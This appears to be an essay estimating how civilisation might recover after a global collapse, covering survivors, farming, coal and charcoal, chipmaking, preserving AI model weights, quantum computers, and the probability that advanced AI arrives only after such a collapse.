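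A surviving language model could be very useful in the early years of recovery. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that library books often explain current methods, which are too big a leap for people starting from nothing. A language model can answer questions at whatever level the survivors have reached, such as how to make sulphuric acid from nearby rocks and scrap. It could also teach chemistry when no chemists were left. People would have to test its advice carefully, because it would make mistakes, and mistakes in chemistry can kill. The best plan might be to have it write manuals and print them while the hardware still worked.

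### People, farms and libraries

Even a terrible disaster would probably leave enough people to start again. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports Rodriguez's finding that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population. At 1% growth a year, 300 people would become eight billion in about 1,700 years. At 0.04%, the average rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, it would take more than 40,000 years.

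A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calculates that roughly this many people were alive in 2500 BC, when Egypt already had cities and pyramids. He refers readers to Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. MacAskill also passes on a good objection to the comparison, that a population that has shrunk to a given size may not fare as well as one that grew to it. He was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now.

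Farming should return fairly easily, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world. Many farmers now plant hybrid crops whose seeds are no good for replanting, so survivors would need older varieties from seed vaults. They could make fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bone. Rodriguez estimates that with crop rotation and decent tools, one farm worker could support five other people. Some countries would have a head start. Australia produces about six times the calories its people eat, so it could lose most of its harvest and still feed them.

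Climate change could prevent a recovery. Rodriguez published her draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts were probably wrong. She said she had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. According to his notes, even 15 degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops.

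Books would also survive in large numbers. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. MacAskill finds evidence for at least 230,000 in such countries, which is still plenty. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

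Books slow the loss of skills, but nobody learns surgery or welding from reading alone. Europeans largely lost the ability to make concrete after the fall of Rome, although Roman concrete buildings still stood around them. In Vanuatu, the Torres Islanders forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and a small group produces few who are better.

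### Coal, charcoal and heat

Early industry ran on coal, and later industry on coal, oil and gas. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", as quoted by the Long Now Foundation.

The main difficulty is reaching the very high temperatures needed to make steel, glass, bricks and cement. Burning fuel is by far the easiest way to do this. Wind and water can drive machinery, but they produce far less heat for the same effort. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight to boil water and run a turbine, but Dartnell says it is hard to get enough heat from them for smelting. Solar panels need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips, so a society would already have to be industrial to make them.

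Oil would be scarce because what remains is mostly hard to reach, but coal would be easier to get. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, a surface mine that needs no deep shafts. It produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850.

That comparison is a little too encouraging, because the mine relies on enormous machines. Without them, its output would depend on manual labour. British miners of the 1850s each raised roughly 250 tonnes a year, so Britain's output took about 200,000 of them. Wyoming's coal is also unsuitable for making coke, the fuel that most blast furnaces use. It would work in boilers and brick kilns, but steelmakers would need coking coal or charcoal.

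A civilisation that used up its coal before collapsing would leave its successors much worse off. MacAskill once suggested buying a coal mine to keep the coal in the ground. Halstead (2022) found in *Should we buy coal mines?* that one of the 30 largest American mines would cost more than $500 million, and that there were probably better ways to limit coal use. A commenter there guessed that the world burns about 1% of its fossil fuel reserves a year. At that rate, a collapse in the next 30 years would leave about 70% of today's reserves. AI could well arrive in fewer than 30 years, so a collapse before then would probably leave coal available. The commenter also guessed that doubling the remaining fuel would cut the risk of never recovering by only 5%.

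Survivors without coal nearby could burn wood, or bake it into charcoal, which burns hot enough to smelt iron. Brazil still makes some of its steel with charcoal. A hectare of coppice, which is woodland cut for regrowth, yields as much energy each year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal, according to Dartnell's essay. Replacing Britain's 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850 would therefore have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, a fifth to two-fifths of the country. Charcoal would take even more land, because making it loses at least half of the wood's energy.

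After a collapse there would be fewer people to feed, and Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. But as the population recovered, farms and forests would compete for land again. England had this problem in Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns grew expensive and people began turning to coal. So charcoal can restart industry, but it can't support anything like today's economy. Replacing all the coal the world now burns would take an area of coppice about as large as all the world's cropland.

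Hydropower could supply much of the remaining energy. Survivors could repair some existing dams, and simple generators are not hard to build. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating ones from car alternators. A region with plenty of rivers could also use electric arc furnaces to melt steel without burning much fuel. Scale would be the limit, since the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, most of what the converted windmill produced.

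Scrap metal would make rebuilding industry easier than building it was the first time. Miners have already dug up the metal, and Dartnell points out that even badly rusted steel is a rich ore. Melting scrap aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make new aluminium. Salvaged tools could save even more time. Machine tools use precise metal screw threads to cut other parts accurately, and a survivor could take one from an old lathe. Rodriguez says the first such thread took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make.

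Some countries have industrialised without much coal. MacAskill's notes mention that Argentina and Brazil relied at first on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines mainly on oil. But all three could buy machinery from countries that had already industrialised, which would be impossible if the whole world were starting again.

### How long industry would take to return

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so we can't tell how much it depended on luck. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines in the 11th century, and some historians think it came close to industrialising. Others think Britain's revolution needed an unusual mixture of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. Other countries then copied Britain, so we can't know whether they would have industrialised on their own.

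Rodriguez assumes that industry takes about 10,000 years to follow farming, as it did the first time, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then estimates that survivors would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster, based on five guesses about what would help or hinder them.

| What changes the speed | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Scrap and tools, less the lost natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
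| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

The low ends multiply to about 2.7 and the high ends to 90. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the range would be 0.5 to 9, and her best guess for the recovery time would rise from 100–3,700 years to 1,100–18,000 years.

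She also puts the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, but this is only the chance that no natural disaster, such as an asteroid, wipes out humanity before industry returns. The figure depends on the assumption that industry would eventually return if people survived, and that assumption is in doubt.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, uses history and archaeology to estimate how long recovery would take. Moving from hunting and gathering to settled farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial state another 2,500, and reaching a modern economy another 500. China moved most of its workers out of farming in about 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that already had it. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is likely but is much less sure about the return to a modern economy.

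| Starting point | End point | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Modern economy | 5,000 years (3,400 to 8,500) | Jehn |
| Hunting and gathering, with old books and tools | Industry | 100 to 3,700 years | Rodriguez, best guess |
| Hunting and gathering, with old books and tools | Industry | 1,000 to 33,000 years | Rodriguez, pessimistic |
| Pre-industrial state | Modern economy | 500 years | Jehn |
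| First steam-powered factories | Modern AI | About 240 years | What happened |

How quickly survivors could rebuild depends most on what they still had after the collapse. People with farms, schools and some working machines could skip thousands of years of development. One of Rodriguez's readers expected that after most collapses, survivors would be well into 20th-century technology again within ten years. That is far too optimistic if most engineers are dead, but it might be about right for a country that escaped the worst of the disaster.

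### From sand to processors

A country can have steelworks and railways and still be far from able to make a computer chip. Chipmaking starts with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Workers heat it with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon about 99% pure. They turn this into a gas, distil it repeatedly, and deposit it as solid silicon that is at least 99.9999999% pure. Then they melt the silicon at more than 1,400°C, pull out a single large crystal and saw it into thin wafers.

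Lithography prints a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove parts of the coating, and other machines etch the exposed silicon, add impurities that change how it conducts, or lay down metal. A modern processor goes through this cycle dozens of times, for a total of about a thousand steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, only one chip in about 23,000 would work, compared with more than a third of chips at 99.9%.

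Small workshops can make crude chips. Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made one with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage in 2021. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300. But Zeloof bought his pure silicon, chemicals and second-hand equipment from an existing industry. His chip was also far simpler than Nvidia's H100, which is used to train AI models and has 80 billion transistors.

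Better chips need a big market because the factories cost so much. A $20 billion factory adds $200 to the price of each chip if it makes 100 million of them, and $200,000 if it makes 100,000. Suppliers need a big market too. A silicon wafer 300 millimetres across weighs about 125 grams, so a factory that used 1,000 a month would need only 1.5 tonnes of silicon a year, while a modern purification plant makes tens of thousands of tonnes. Makers of lenses, gases and lithography machines also need many customers, and no single country today produces everything that a leading chip factory uses.

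A government could pay for the first small batches of chips. The US government bought nearly all the earliest integrated circuits, for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. As chips became cheaper, manufacturers used them in calculators, computers and phones, and sales in each new market paid for the next generation of factories. A recovering civilisation would probably have to repeat this process, with enough people and trade to support it. Eighty million survivors scattered across the world, about as many people as live in Germany, would not be enough to make advanced chips.

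Having the designs would save some time, because the survivors' descendants would know that silicon works, that transistors can shrink and that large neural networks can learn, and could skip many dead ends. But they would still need to make precise machines and pure materials. The Soviet Union had American chips to copy and plenty of good engineers, and still stayed years behind. If the original rise took about 240 years from the first steam-powered factories, a restart from the same level with good records might take one or two centuries. That is only a guess, but it falls between China's 50 years with outside help and Jehn's 500 without it.

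Models preserved from before the collapse could shorten the last stage. Training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A million processors from around the year 2000, each doing a billion operations a second, would need about 1,200 years to repeat that. Running a trained model takes far less computation. A small model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion operations for each token, so one of those processors could produce a token every 16 seconds, given enough memory. A civilisation that had preserved the weights could therefore use AI decades before it could train its own.

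Preserving model weights for centuries would be hard. Digital storage decays, and the machines that read it break. Paper lasts, but at 3,000 bytes a page, Llama 3 405B would fill about 270 million pages. After the Second World War, Harvard's librarian, Keyes Metcalf, drew up a plan of similar size to microfilm 500,000 important books, or 250 million pages, in case of nuclear war. Harvard dropped the idea, partly because news of it might have caused a panic. A small model compressed to four gigabytes would need only about 1.3 million pages, but it would be less capable than advanced machine intelligence, which nobody would have built before the collapse.

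### The extra wait for quantum computers

A successor civilisation would almost certainly build ordinary computers before quantum ones. Every leading design for a quantum computer needs ordinary chips to send precisely timed signals to the qubits, read the results and work out which errors have occurred. Superconducting qubits also have to be cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, in refrigerators that use helium-3. This rare isotope comes mainly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments make for nuclear weapons. Quantum computers based on trapped ions or neutral atoms don't need these refrigerators, but they need very stable lasers and a nearly perfect vacuum.

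If machine intelligence needs quantum computers, a successor civilisation might have to wait 50 years longer than if ordinary chips were enough. This is a rough estimate from our own history. Researchers built the first transistor in 1947 and the first working two-qubit gate 48 years later, in 1995. IBM hopes to finish its Starling quantum computer in 2029, 58 years after the first microprocessor, and Starling would still be much too small to run an AI.

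Fifty years is short compared with a recovery that takes centuries, but the new civilisation would have modern weapons during those years and could collapse again. At the two hazard rates used for our own civilisation, 0.105% and 1% a year, the chance of another collapse in that time would be 5% or 39%. A third attempt would be harder than the second. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

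### The chance that AI comes only after a collapse

Three things have to happen for AI to arrive only after a collapse, so its probability is a product:

P(AI only after collapse) = P(collapse first) × P(industry recovers, given collapse) × P(successors build AI, given recovery).

The last factor includes whether people would choose to build AI as well as whether they could. Jehn points out that people might see the ruins as a reason to recreate what we had or as a warning against it. If AI had helped to cause the collapse, many survivors would reject it. Rodriguez doubts that a ban on technology would last, because every group would have to keep to it for centuries while giving up obvious benefits. A ban on advanced AI alone would be easier to keep, since people could still have tractors and antibiotics, but it too would have to last for as long as anyone could make the chips.

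For an example, take the 5% chance of a collapse before AI that comes from giving 90% weight to the low hazard rate and 10% to the high one. Suppose that industry recovers after 85% of collapses. This is lower than Rodriguez's estimate, to allow for permanent stagnation. Suppose also that 80% of recovered civilisations go on to build advanced machine intelligence. Then

0.05 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.034,

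or 3.4%. The other 1.6% is the chance that civilisation collapses and nobody ever builds it.

The last two numbers are guesses, but they matter less than the first, because the answer could not exceed 5% even if recovery and AI were both certain after a collapse. The commenter on Halstead's post made a similar calculation for the opposite outcome, multiplying a 2% chance of collapse by a 5% chance that industry never recovers to get 0.1%. The 2% applied mostly to cases in which AI was still very far off.

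If machine intelligence needs quantum computers, the first and last factors change. If the hardware takes 30 years and learning to use it takes a median of 21 more, the same weighting of the hazard rates gives about a 10% chance that collapse comes first. If the longer path to AI after a collapse also cuts the last factor from 80% to 60%, the chance that AI comes only after a collapse rises by half to 5.1%, and the chance that a collapse prevents it for good triples to 4.9%.
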